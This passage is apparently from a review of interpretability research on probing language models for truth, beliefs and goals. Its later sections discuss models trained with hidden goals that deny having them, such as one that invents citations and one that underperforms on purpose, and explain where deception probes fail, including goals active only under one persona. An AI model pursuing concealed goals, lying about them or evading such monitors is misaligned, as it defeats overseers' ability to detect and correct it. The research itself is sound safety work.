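Azaria and Mitchell collected 6,084 statements about cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts, about half of them true. They trained an MLP probe with three hidden layers on five of the topics and tested it on the sixth, so the probe could succeed only by using something that the topics share.

At the best layer, the probe averaged 71% accuracy on the language model OPT-6.7b and 83% on Llama 2-7b. The same kind of probe scored only 54% on BERT's vectors. OPT-6.7b also scored 54% when the researchers showed it a few labelled examples and asked whether each statement was true. The probe was less accurate, at most 64%, on 245 sentences that OPT-6.7b had written, partly because it classified about 70% of them as true. Raising the threshold for "true" increased its accuracy to 71%.

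### Contrast-consistent search

A supervised probe needs people to label the statements, and people are sometimes wrong or don't know. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed a method that needs no labels, contrast-consistent search (CCS). It relies on the fact that "yes" and "no" can't both be the right answer to a clear question. It works as follows:

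1. Turn each question into two texts, x⁺, which answers "Yes", and x⁻, which answers "No", and record the model's representation of each.
2. Subtract the average "Yes" vector from every "Yes" vector, and the average "No" vector from every "No" vector. This is meant to stop the probe from simply detecting which answer the text contains.
3. Train a linear probe p, which gives each text a probability of being true, to minimise this loss, averaged over all the questions:

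L = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The first term is the consistency loss, which is zero if the two probabilities add up to one. A probe could achieve that by always answering 0.5, so the second term, the confidence loss, pushes one of the two probabilities towards zero. Here are some possible outputs for the question "Are cats mammals?"

| p("Yes") | p("No") | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
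|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

To answer a question, CCS averages p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻), which gives "yes" a probability of 0.85 in the first row. The last two rows give opposite answers but have the same loss, so the loss can't determine which end of the scale means "true". Burns and colleagues used whichever assignment gave the higher accuracy on the test set, so a CCS probe can't score below 50%.

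CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy over ten datasets and five models, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers (after a correction for favouring one answer) and 83.7% for a supervised probe. In another test, the prompt began with incorrectly answered questions, to mislead the models. This lowered the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. The probe seemed to find information that the model's answers didn't reflect. But according to a footnote, correctly answered questions had a similar effect on the models, so UnifiedQA's accuracy may have dropped because the prompt was unusual, rather than because the model imitated the wrong answers.

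### Failure on negated sentences

*Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, preprint 2023, published in *Philosophical Studies* in 2025) tested both methods on LLaMA-30b. Azaria and Mitchell's statements contained few negations, so Levinstein and Herrmann wrote negated versions of some statements about scientific facts and companies, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The table shows the supervised probes' accuracy, in per cent, at three late layers.

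| Test statements | Training statements | Last layer | Fourth from last | Eighth from last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | Other topics, not negated | 82.6 | 82.1 | 81.0 |
| Negated facts | Other topics, not negated | 40.8 | 37.3 | 37.3 |
| Negated facts | All topics, plus negated companies | 52.6 | 56.8 | 60.1 |
| Companies | Other topics, not negated | 72.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 |
| Negated companies | Other topics, not negated | 55.5 | 46.0 | 43.1 |
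| Negated companies | All topics, plus negated facts | 56.7 | 62.9 | 59.6 |

A probe that was right on 82% of the original facts but ignored the word "not" would be right on about 18% of the negated ones, because it would give each the same answer as its original. The probes scored 37% to 41%, which suggests that they were partly responding to whether the things in a sentence belong together, such as the earth, the sun and orbiting. Probes trained on both the original facts and another topic's negations reached 60% accuracy at best.

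CCS did no better. Levinstein and Herrmann used each statement and its negation as a contrast pair, and the probes reached a very low loss but only 50% to 57% accuracy. At the last layer, the average output was 0.968 for the original sentences and 0.035 for the negated ones, so the probe had mostly learned to detect negation. Subtracting each group's average vector should have prevented this, but the probes behind these figures had a hidden layer. The subtraction, like LEACE, gives both groups the same average vector, so a linear probe couldn't have used the shortcut in the same way. But accuracy stayed low across the variety of methods and settings Levinstein and Herrmann tried.

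### Other properties that fit the loss

Levinstein and Herrmann argue that better datasets wouldn't solve the problem. Researchers can train and test a supervised probe only on statements whose truth is settled, and many other properties coincide with truth on such statements. A probe might be detecting that a statement is commonly believed, easy to verify online or accepted by scientists. This problem of correlated labels is unusually hard to fix here because separating truth from expert opinion would require statements on which the experts are wrong, and nobody can label those reliably.

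CCS avoids labels, but consistency doesn't single out truth either. For any statement x and property P, the laws of probability guarantee that:

Pr(x and P) + Pr(not x, or not P) = 1

Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that a probe for "true and commonly believed" could be as consistent as a probe for truth. This isn't quite right if the probe applies the same test to both sentences in a pair. When a fact is little known, neither it nor its negation is both true and commonly believed, so the probe would give both sentences a probability near zero and incur a high loss. The argument works better for one person's opinions. If a customer has a view on every question, "the customer believes this" is true of exactly one answer in each pair.

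In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved a more general result. Any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it has an even number of letters, can be written as a function h that equals 1 or 0. If a probe outputs p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h, both parts of the loss are zero. The theorem doesn't show that a linear probe can compute h or that training would find it, so the researchers ran experiments on the language model Chinchilla-70B.

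Farquhar and colleagues first added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. CCS then did no better than guessing at whether a review was positive, and many of the probes identified the random word perfectly. Next, the researchers inserted a character's opinion, such as "Alice thinks it is positive". The probes learned to predict Alice's opinion instead of the reviewer's. The researchers acknowledge that the probes may only have detected whether the same word, "positive" or "negative", appeared twice.

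A third experiment left Alice's opinion implicit. In the prompt's examples, she classified texts by topic and always gave the wrong answer about companies because she dislikes capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes gave the wrong answer that Alice would have given. These probes differed from the successful ones only in their random starting weights. CCS can therefore find a simulated speaker's view, and its loss does not distinguish that view from the model's.

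Supervised probes did well in all of these experiments, so the information about the reviews and topics was still there. CCS also agreed with principal component analysis more often than two unrelated methods of the same accuracy would, although principal component analysis ignores consistency and finds the direction of greatest variation. CCS seems to find whichever difference is most prominent once the "Yes" and "No" averages are removed. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) notes that this difference need not be knowledge.

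### Why probes and answers disagree

Sometimes a probe gives the right answer when the model gives a wrong one, and some researchers have compared this to human deception. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, checked how confident the probe and the model were when they disagreed. Suppose the model gives the wrong answer a probability of 95% and the probe gives the right answer 52%. The probe counts as correct, but 52% is close to chance, so this is poor evidence that the model knew the answer. If the probe had given the right answer 95%, the case would look more like deception.

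The study tested two models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, on three sets of questions. The table gives accuracy in per cent for GPT-J. The last column gives the accuracy from a weighted average of the probe's and the model's probabilities.

| Questions | Model's answers | Linear probe | Average of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes-no questions from web searches) | 61.8 | 62.5 | 62.7 |
| SciQ (science exam questions) | 84.1 | 88.6 | 90.5 |
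| CREAK (true and false claims) | 50.4 | 71.0 | 71.3 |

Liu and colleagues attribute much of the gap to calibration, or how well a stated probability matches the actual chance of being right. The probes were well calibrated, while the models were often confident and wrong. On BoolQ and SciQ, the model was right and the probe wrong nearly as often as the reverse, and the two rarely gave opposite answers with high confidence. On SciQ, averaging the two also helped, so each had information that the other lacked.

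Only CREAK produced many confident disagreements in which the probe was right, and on that dataset the model did no better than guessing. The researchers used one prompt for each experiment and think a better prompt would probably change the CREAK results substantially. The comparison also favours the probe, which was trained on many labelled examples while the model was given none. After Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT2-XL on the questions, its answers were more accurate than the probe's by 6.9 points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK, and less accurate by 1.7 on BoolQ. A probe's higher accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a model believes one thing and says another.

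### Larger models, later layers and harder statements

The failure on negation depended on the model. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* trained simple probes on ordinary statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes failed on all six topics with Llama-2-7B. They generalised on four with Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, on five with Llama-3.1-70B, and on all six with its instruction-tuned version. The paper counts any AUROC above 0.5 as success, which is a low standard, but the trend suggests that more capable models represent truth more consistently.

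A probe's accuracy also depends on the layer it is trained on. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a linear probe at every layer of an instruction-trained Llama-3.1-8B on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France." From layer 4 onward, the probes classified new statements of this kind almost perfectly. On negated statements, however, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near zero, meaning they ranked almost every false statement above the true ones. They apparently detected that Paris and France belong together, regardless of the "not". Probes in the middle layers handled negation well.

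Researchers who probe only one layer can therefore reach the wrong conclusion about a whole model. This doesn't fully explain Levinstein and Herrmann's result, though, because they probed late layers. LLaMA-30b was an older model, and its training may have mattered more than its size.

Poulis and colleagues also found that truth becomes readable much later when the model has to work something out, as in "(37 + 15) − 4 = 48" or a claim about how many of five listed cities are in Germany. Probes generalised poorly to statements that need several such steps. Asking the model to judge whether a statement is correct changed the directions the probes found, and could improve generalisation to other simple facts. Poulis and colleagues note that *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025), which tested probes on altered statements, also found probes more fragile than earlier work had assumed.

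Two papers seem to disagree about whether a model has one direction for truth. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that probes transferred between sets of general factual questions but not to specialised domains, and that the directions for different domains were at right angles. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that probes on Llama-3.3-70B transferred well between five types of truth. Those probes failed on sycophantic lies, which tell users what they want to hear, but a probe trained on all the domains together did well on each of them.

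The results differ partly because the 2025 paper studied whether the model's own answers were correct, while the work on transfer between types of truth studied statements that the model reads. The probe trained on all the domains is also weaker evidence for a general truth direction than it seems. If each domain had its own truth direction, at right angles to the others, a probe could add them together and work in every domain it was trained on. A better test is whether the probe works in a domain left out of training.

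### Four conditions for a belief-like state

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four conditions for calling an internal representation belief-like. A representation can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree.

| Condition | What it requires | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The decoded beliefs are mostly true where the model should know the answer | A probe's score |
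| Coherence | They fit together across negations, combinations and rewordings | The same probe's outputs on related sentences |
| Uniformity | The same decoding method works across subjects | The probe's score on subjects not used to train it |
| Use | The model uses the representation as a belief to produce its output | Interventions, checked on many tasks |

Herrmann and Levinstein make accuracy a condition for belief, even though people can have false beliefs. They argue that the reason to attribute beliefs to a model is to explain its success, and that true beliefs explain success better than false ones. They treat true beliefs as a starting point and want to extend the method to systematic errors later.

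But a probe's accuracy can't show whether it tracks the model's beliefs or the truth. Levinstein and Herrmann give the example of an investor whose uncle is always wrong about the stock market. The investor makes good forecasts by reversing everything the uncle says, but the uncle doesn't believe those forecasts. A supervised probe could likewise reverse a model's mistakes, because it is trained to match the truth. If a model consistently believes a false statement, a probe for its beliefs should label that statement true.

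Researchers could test this by giving a model a false belief. According to *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026), Slocum and colleagues found in 2025 that fine-tuning can implant beliefs that behave much like genuine knowledge, though beliefs that contradict basic facts about the world remain brittle. If fine-tuning made a model believe that ionizers relieve asthma, a probe trained on other subjects should start classifying that claim as true.

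In the results on negation and larger models, current models do much better on coherence than LLaMA-30b did, at least for simple facts, but the evidence for uniformity is mixed. Herrmann and Levinstein include uniformity as a condition partly because a uniform representation is easier for people to study. They would still accept a method that probes different layers for different kinds of statement if it worked reliably across subjects.

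A probe's score cannot show that the model uses the representation the probe finds. Herrmann and Levinstein describe an experiment by Marks and Tegmark, who asked a model whether a statement was true and shifted the model's activations from the "true" side to the "false" side, or the reverse. If the shift systematically makes the model's answers worse, that is evidence that the model uses the representation to judge truth. A belief should also affect more than direct answers, so shifting the representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity should stop the model from recommending an umbrella to someone going out in the rain.

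Testing whether a model uses a belief is harder than testing whether it uses grammatical number, because the effect of a belief depends on the model's goals and on what else it represents. A model whose goal is to inform a customer about ionizers and one whose goal is to mislead her would use the same belief to write opposite replies.

### Belief, acceptance and behaviour

Some critics reject the search for beliefs altogether. Bender and colleagues (2021) and Shanahan (2022) argue that a language model only predicts which words follow others, and so has no notion of truth. Levinstein and Herrmann object that this confuses a system's goal with how the system reaches it. An investor may care only about profit and still need beliefs about companies to earn it. Similarly, tracking what is true may help a model predict the next word. This argument shows only that models could have beliefs, so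 Levinstein and Herrmann call whether they do largely an empirical question.

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (*Philosophy of AI*, 2026), Goldstein and Levinstein make the stronger claim that language models meet the conditions of each of the main philosophical theories of representation. They argue, for example, that a model's internal states carry information about the world, affect its output, and have a structure that mirrors what they represent. They count probes as evidence that the states carry information. In one of their examples, a model was trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, and probes could read the contents of each square from its activations with an error rate of 1.7%.

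They do not conclude that language models have beliefs, because almost every theory of belief also requires stable dispositions to act. They consider the evidence that models have such dispositions inconclusive, although models' behaviour in games is suggestive.

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, doubt that meeting all four conditions is enough to make a representation a belief. It could instead reflect acceptance, which means treating something as true for practical purposes without necessarily believing it. A lawyer might accept that a client is innocent while preparing the defence. Like a belief, an accepted claim affects what someone does, has to fit with other claims, and can concern any subject, so a representation of it could meet all four conditions. But belief responds to evidence and stays the same across contexts, while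 acceptance can change with what is at stake.

Suppose a model treats "ionizers relieve asthma" as true when it helps a customer choose between two vacuum cleaners. Researchers could raise the stakes by having the customer ask whether she can stop using her inhaler. If the model then stops relying on the claim with no new evidence, it had probably only accepted the claim, not believed it. Researchers could also keep the stakes the same and show the model a medical trial in which ionizers had no effect, which should change the model's belief if it had one.

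Friedman and Duede consider probes too coarse to make this distinction, and a score from a single dataset is too coarse. But researchers could run the same probe in each of these conversations and see whether its output changes along with the advice. The results would add to the behavioural evidence.

*The MASK Benchmark* (2025) tests whether models lie. It uses related questions to find out what they believe, and larger models more often answer consistently. This is some behavioural evidence of stable beliefs, but training a model to play one assistant would also produce consistent answers. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to ask the questions when the model plays other roles and when mistakes have different consequences.

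## Whether probes can find a model's goals

Researchers can check a truth probe against statements known to be true or false, such as "Paris is in France," but they have no comparable list of a language model's goals. Labels are easy to get for goals described in the text, but a model can represent those goals without having them.

### Represented goals and goals of the model

A represented goal is information in the activations about anyone's goal. A goal of the model is a state of the model that steers its outputs towards an outcome across varied situations. One state can be both, so we have to look at how it affects the outputs.

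Suppose a language model writes a commentary on a chess game. To explain the moves, it has to represent that White wants to exchange queens and that Black wants to attack White's king. A probe might find both goals in the same vector, but the model only represents them and isn't trying to achieve either. If White's plan fails, the model describes the failure and goes on to the next move.

Suppose a prompt tells a model to book the cheapest train to Leeds. If the first website is down, the model tries another, and if the cheapest train is full, it looks for the next cheapest. The model represents the user's goal, and this representation guides how it responds to obstacles, so it also works as the model's goal during the task. The goal stays the same across websites and timetables, but if the prompt says "fastest" instead of "cheapest", the model looks for the fastest train.

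The vacuum-cleaner model may be like the train-booking agent. If it uses its representation of the salesperson's aim to adapt its replies to each customer's objection, the aim works as a goal while the prompt assigns that role. The customer's wish to spend less is only a represented goal. A goal the model had in every role would have to appear under both prompts. For example, the model might nudge customers towards one brand both as a salesperson and as an adviser, and favour that brand in a product review written with no assigned role.

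### Why goals are harder to probe than grammar or facts

The most basic difficulty is that nobody can supply true labels for a model's own goals, whereas linguists can label the tense of a verb and anyone can look up the capital of France. Each substitute measures something else. Labels taken from the prompt describe the goal of the simulated speaker. Labels taken from behaviour, such as whether a reply recommends a purchase, train a probe to predict behaviour, which may come from a style or habit rather than a goal. Researchers could also ask the model about its goals, but the answer might be false or might describe the goals of the assistant it is playing.

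Researchers also have to choose in advance which property a probe will look for. A probe trained to tell selling from informing can't reveal that the model is trying to prolong the conversation, even if that aim would be easy to decode. There is no list of goals to test comparable to the fairly complete list of grammatical categories.

A goal is also harder to identify than the tense of a sentence, because it is apparent only across different situations. A vector recorded in one conversation may contain the state responsible, but researchers can show that the state works as a goal only by comparing many conversations.

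A footnote in Andreas defines a desire as a part of an agent's state that is independent of what the agent has observed but has high mutual information with its actions. If the agent is the language model, a goal stated in the prompt doesn't meet the first condition, because the model observes the prompt. But a habit can meet both conditions without being a desire. If a model overuses the word "amazing" whatever it reads, the cause is independent of its observations and helps predict its words. To exclude habits like this, the definition would also have to require that the actions tend towards some outcome.

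Finally, a model may pursue an outcome without any separate state that represents it. Training might give the vacuum-cleaner model hundreds of small habits, such as mentioning instalments after the word "expensive" and suction after the word "noise". Together these habits could sell many vacuum cleaners, even though nothing in the activations represents a sale. Such a model has no goal in the sense defined above, so a probe for one would rightly fail. The model would still put the same pressure on customers to buy, and would behave differently from a model with the goal only when a customer raised an objection that no habit covered.

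### The evidence in 2022

Andreas's evidence that language models represent desires was weaker than the evidence for intentions and beliefs. The case studies of intentions and beliefs included probes and edits to activations, while the case study of desires used only prompts.

Andreas discusses results from TruthfulQA, a set of questions by Lin, Hilton and Evans for which the most common answer on the internet is wrong. About 38% of a model's answers were true when it was given an ordinary question-and-answer prompt. This rose to about 58% when the prompt described the answers as the careful work of a Professor Smith and gave examples of truthful answers to other questions. It fell below 20% when the prompt was full of conspiracy theories. Andreas counts this as evidence both that models represent an author's goals and that these representations affect what they write.

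The experiment shows that the model could give more true answers than it normally did, and that a prompt describing a truthful author brought some of them out. Nobody examined the activations, so the experiment doesn't show what changed inside the model. The model may have represented Professor Smith's desire to tell the truth, or it may only have recognised a kind of text in which sober answers are common. That prompt also combined a description of the goal with examples, so we can't tell which mattered. Andreas acknowledges that the case studies show only "narrow slices" of beliefs, desires and intentions that are useful for specific tasks.

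### An agent in a maze

Four years later, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) made a much more detailed attempt in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They studied GPT-OSS-20B, a language model that reasons in text before it answers. The prompt shows a maze as a grid of symbols, with A for the agent, G for the goal and # for walls, and includes an instruction to get from A to G in as few steps as possible. The model chooses one move, receives the updated grid and chooses again. The grids ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 cells, and from open rooms to dense mazes.

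The model chose fewer optimal moves on larger and denser grids. Its performance didn't change significantly when the researchers rotated, reflected or transposed a grid, or swapped the start and the goal. We would expect these results from an agent that is trying to reach G and has limited skill.

The researchers also put keys in some of the mazes. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When there was no door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. But the prompt for these mazes explains how to collect keys and open doors, which could also have led the agent to go for the key. The behaviour doesn't show whether the model had a second goal or was distracted.

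The researchers recorded the model's activations at three tokens just before it began to reason and three just after it finished. They trained probes to take these activations and the coordinates of one grid cell, and to classify that cell as agent, goal, wall, open space or padding (cells outside a smaller grid). Applying a probe to every cell produced what they call a cognitive map.

An MLP probe classified roughly 70% of cells correctly, and 75.7% on 11 × 11 grids, where a linear probe classified 39.1% correctly. The MLP probe labelled between 83% and 99% of the true goal cells correctly, depending on grid size, but also labelled several nearby cells as goals. The cell it rated most likely to be the goal was on average less than two steps from the real one. After the model had reasoned, the accuracy of the map fell from 75% to 60%.

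They then checked whether the model's moves made sense on the decoded map, even when those moves were mistakes on the real map. The table gives percentages.

| Grid | Moves optimal on the real grid | Moves optimal on the decoded map | Mistakes on the real grid that were optimal on the decoded map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 | 97.3 | 90.1 | 48.3 |
| 9 × 9 | 95.2 | 88.2 | 42.4 |
| 11 × 11 | 84.1 | 77.3 | 74.2 |
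| 13 × 13 | 79.4 | 78.5 | 64.5 |
| 15 × 15 | 78.7 | 78.5 | 60.1 |
| Average | 86.9 | 82.5 | 57.9 |

Arghal and colleagues conclude that the model's actions are broadly consistent with its internal map, and that many of its mistakes come from an inaccurate map rather than from a lack of goal-directedness.

Another probe, a small transformer, predicted the model's next ten moves from its activations. The best version got the next move right 66.5% of the time after the model had reasoned and 41.5% before, compared with 25% for random guessing. Before the model reasoned, the probe got all of the first five moves right 7.3% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for random guessing.

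### What the decoded map shows about the goal

The prompt contains the whole grid, so the probes decoded information that the model had just read. Nikolaou and colleagues' theorem implies that some function of the activations could almost certainly recover all of that information. The MLP probe's success shows that some of it was fairly easy to extract from the activations at a few tokens that follow the grid. This shows something about how the model carries information forward, but it isn't evidence that the model wants to reach G.

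The experiment varied only the location of G, and the instruction was always to reach it. The "goal" label therefore marks the position of a letter, just as the "agent" label marks the position of an A. A better test would use the same grids with different instructions, such as to reach G, avoid G, or count the walls. If the probe found G equally well under all of them, it would be detecting the letter's position rather than the model's goal.

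Neither the main experiments nor the appendices include probes trained on control labels or on an untrained copy of the model. This matters because the probes had 1,024 hidden units and received each cell's coordinates. The outer cells of these grids are walls (40 of the 121 cells in an 11 × 11 grid), so a probe given only the coordinates and the grid size could label a third of the cells correctly. For the ten-move predictions, the researchers varied the decoder's size and argued that a decoder that solved the maze by itself should improve as it grew. The largest of the three didn't consistently do better, but the decoders were trained on only 3,000 examples, and a large one may have overfitted them.

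The comparison between the two kinds of probe has a different problem. Arghal and colleagues take the linear probe's low accuracy to suggest that the model encodes the map non-linearly. Their linear probe gives each class c a score for the cell at (x, y):

score = w_c · h + u_c x + v_c y + b_c

The activations h are the same for every cell of a grid, so they can only add the same constant to a class's score in every cell. The cells that the probe assigns to a class must therefore form a single convex region, as in Köhn's account of linear classifiers. The wall around the edge of a grid is a ring, which isn't convex, so a linear probe of this form could not identify it correctly even if the activations recorded every wall linearly. Training a separate linear probe for each cell would be a fairer test.

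The table of moves also supports the conclusion less well than it seems to. If the model believed the decoded map and acted on its beliefs, its moves should fit that map better than the real grid. They fitted the real grid better at every size. Of the moves that were wrong on the decoded map, between 61% and 87% were right on the real grid. Arghal and colleagues reply that they had reduced a blurred map to one position for the agent and one for the goal. When they allowed several likely positions, the moves fitted the decoded maps better than the real grid, but allowing more positions gives any move more chances to count as optimal.

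The figure for mistakes needs a baseline too. The decoded maps often left out walls, so if a model headed straight for G and hit a wall, its move would often look right on the decoded map, whether the model had failed to represent the wall or had represented it and planned badly.

In their last experiment, the researchers copied activations between pairs of 7 × 7 grids that called for different moves. Copying them at any one of three layers changed none of 456 choices. Copying them at all layers, either at the grid's tokens or at the token just before the answer, changed the choice every time. But copying all layers at the grid's tokens is nearly the same as showing the model the other grid, and copying all layers just before the answer transfers the finished decision. As with other failed swaps, the failures at single layers don't prove that the model ignores what the probes found.

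### When the model doesn't act on what a probe finds

A follow-up by an overlapping team makes the 66.5% figure for the next move look less like evidence of a plan. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used the same language model on a 9 × 9 grid with a key and a door. They interrupted its reasoning at many points and made it choose a move at once. The choice typically stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning, and by the end it always matched the move the model then made. A probe applied after the reasoning is therefore detecting a decision the model has already reached and may have already written down.

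Okcu and colleagues also show how much a probe for goals can depend on its labels. In a grid with four rooms, they used activations to give each position a value, and predicted that the agent would move to the neighbouring position with the highest value. They fitted these values once to the optimal moves and once to the moves the model made. The predictions matched 96.0% of the optimal moves and 45.4% of the model's own.

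The researchers conclude that the activations contain a clearer ordering of good and bad moves than the model's behaviour shows. Another explanation is that the predictor learned the route to the goal from the first set of labels. Optimal moves follow a simple rule from one position to the next, so a predictor that can tell roughly where the agent is can learn that rule. The model's own moves are partly random and harder to learn. Under either explanation, someone who had only the 96% figure might wrongly conclude that they had found what the model was going to do.

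In three other cases, the model moved into a wall although it correctly reported, when asked separately, that the way was blocked. Editing the activations gave little control over the model's moves. Adding a direction associated with a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, no more than a random direction did. But adding a sentence to the model's reasoning stating that its second choice was correct changed its choice in 62.5% of cases, even when it had been at least 95% certain. Okcu and colleagues caution that other edits to the activations might work. At those tokens, they could decode well how decided the model was, but not which move it favoured, so the failed edits don't show that the model doesn't use a well-decoded representation of the move.

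### Measuring goal-directedness from behaviour

Researchers can also study how strongly a model pursues a goal without looking inside it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as a model's tendency to use its resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. They compare how well the model does with how well it could do:

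GD = (R_actual − R_random) / (R_capable − R_random)

R_actual is the model's average result, R_random is the result of acting at random, and R_capable is the best result the model's abilities allow. A model that scores 1 uses its abilities fully, but it may still do the task badly if those abilities are poor.

In one task, the model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres high. It can measure each block as often as it likes, but the measurements are noisy. To estimate R_capable, the researchers asked the model only to find the height of one block, recorded its errors, and simulated which blocks it would choose if it measured equally well in the full task. For example, if two random blocks give a 15 cm tower on average, the model's measuring skill would allow 17 cm, and it actually reaches 16 cm, its score is (16 − 15) / (17 − 15) = 0.5.

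Most of the eight models tested, which were current in early 2025, scored below 1 on at least some tasks. All of them took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably take several measurements of each block, then took only one. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped but didn't eliminate the shortfall. The models ranked in roughly the same order across four kinds of task, which suggests that the score reflects something fairly stable about each model.

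Because the researchers set the goal themselves, this measure avoids the labelling problem but can't show what else a model is pursuing. Everitt and colleagues point out that training may have taught models to keep their answers short, which would conflict with measuring blocks many times. A low score could mean that a model is only weakly pursuing the goal of building the tower, that it is also pursuing brevity, or that it failed to see how the parts of the task fit together. The transcripts suggest that this last problem was rare.

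Arghal and colleagues' comparison with the decoded map is also meant to separate a lack of skill or knowledge from a lack of effort. Everitt and colleagues can do this without assuming that a probe has found the model's beliefs, but they must assume that a model tries harder on a small task than on a large one. Neither method can identify a goal that the researchers haven't thought of.

### Models with planted goals

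If researchers train a goal into a model, they have a label for it. In 2025, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a hidden objective into a language model to test ways of uncovering it. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) tested probes on eight such models, all fine-tuned from Qwen3.6-27B to pursue a hidden goal and deny having it when asked. One makes up citations when it answers questions about AI safety. Another recommends renting computing power from Bird Labs, a fictional company.

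The training data for the probes contained about 163,000 conversations, half of which include a knowing falsehood, meaning a statement that the model believes is false. Anyone can recognise these falsehoods from the conversation itself, for example when an assistant denies something it said earlier. The planted goals are a much harder test because the same denial can be true for one model and false for another, so a monitor that reads only the text can't tell which denials are false.

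The researchers asked each model about its real goal and about goals it didn't have. After each denial, they added the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and compared the probe's scores for the answers "Yes" and "No". The AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of the eight models, and 0.81 and 0.83 for two models with goals related to gender. For a model trained to deliberately do badly at mathematics, it was 0.63, not far above guessing.

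Vocabulary and tone can't explain this result, so it is better evidence than a high score on a set of honest and deceptive texts. The probes must have used something that training had changed in the model. Cooney and colleagues, who made seven of the eight models, had found probes ineffective on them, so a probe's training data and design evidently matter a lot.

Researchers have to name a possible goal, ask the model about it and use the probe to check whether the denial looks like a lie, so the probe doesn't find the goal itself. Hollinsworth and colleagues found that comparing the probabilities the models gave to admitting and denying that they had lied worked about as well as probing, with a median AUROC of 0.913 against 0.908 for their most flexible probe. The probes may therefore be detecting something that the models were already close to admitting.

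The labels also assume that a model is lying when it falsely denies having a goal. But a model can behave as if it had a goal without believing that it has one, and its denial would then be false but not a lie. To reduce this risk, the researchers kept only the false denials for which a monitor found signs of lying in the model's written reasoning. This makes the labels more reliable, but it excludes models that pursue an outcome without being aware of it, and probes may be needed most for those models.

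Hollinsworth and colleagues think the mathematics model doesn't always believe it has its planted goal. When they put an example of its deliberate mistakes in the conversation, the probe's AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93. But the example also made the model's denial contradict the conversation, and the probe had learned to recognise falsehoods of that kind. We would therefore expect a higher score even if the model had believed it had the goal all along and the probe had failed to detect that belief.

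The Bird Labs model shows that a model's goal can depend closely on the role it plays. Its training gave it the goal only when the prompt identifies the user as a business customer. With users of the free version, it behaves like the original model. For business customers, the probe had an AUROC of 0.997 and caught 94% of the false denials with 2% false alarms. For free users, it flagged only 2% of the model's denials of the same goal. The researchers suggest that the character the model plays for free users "believes" it has no hidden goal. Someone who tested the model only as a free user would get no sign of the goal from the probe. The researchers list this as a general limitation, since a harmful aim may exist only while a particular character is active.

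### Deception probes on new data

Other researchers have looked for deception without planting a goal. Deceiving means trying to make somebody believe something false, so a probe that reliably detected deception might reveal something about what a model is trying to do.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research trained such probes on Llama-3.3-70B in 2025. The system prompt described the assistant as either honest or deceptive, the user asked for a fact, and the assistant began to state one, with the same unfinished statement in both versions. Bajwa and Poesio (*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, 2026) used the same design with the smaller Llama-3.1-8B and tested five probes. Yoo and Skapars (*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, 2026) also used Llama-3.1-8B, but trained on role-playing scenarios in which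 a character has a reason to lie. The table shows the AUROC on different test sets. For Bajwa and Poesio, it gives the result for the best of the five probes.

| Study | Trained on | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues | "Honest" and "deceptive" prompts | Role-playing | 0.964 |
| Bajwa and Poesio | "Honest" and "deceptive" prompts | New facts, same prompts | 1.000 |
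| Bajwa and Poesio | "Honest" and "deceptive" prompts | AI Liar | 0.992 |
| Bajwa and Poesio | "Honest" and "deceptive" prompts | Role-playing | 0.706 |
| Yoo and Skapars | Role-playing | Concealed insider trading, "confirm" version | 0.874 |
| Yoo and Skapars | Role-playing | Concealed insider trading, "report" version | 0.706 |
| Yoo and Skapars | Role-playing | Deliberately poor answers on safety tests | 0.606 |

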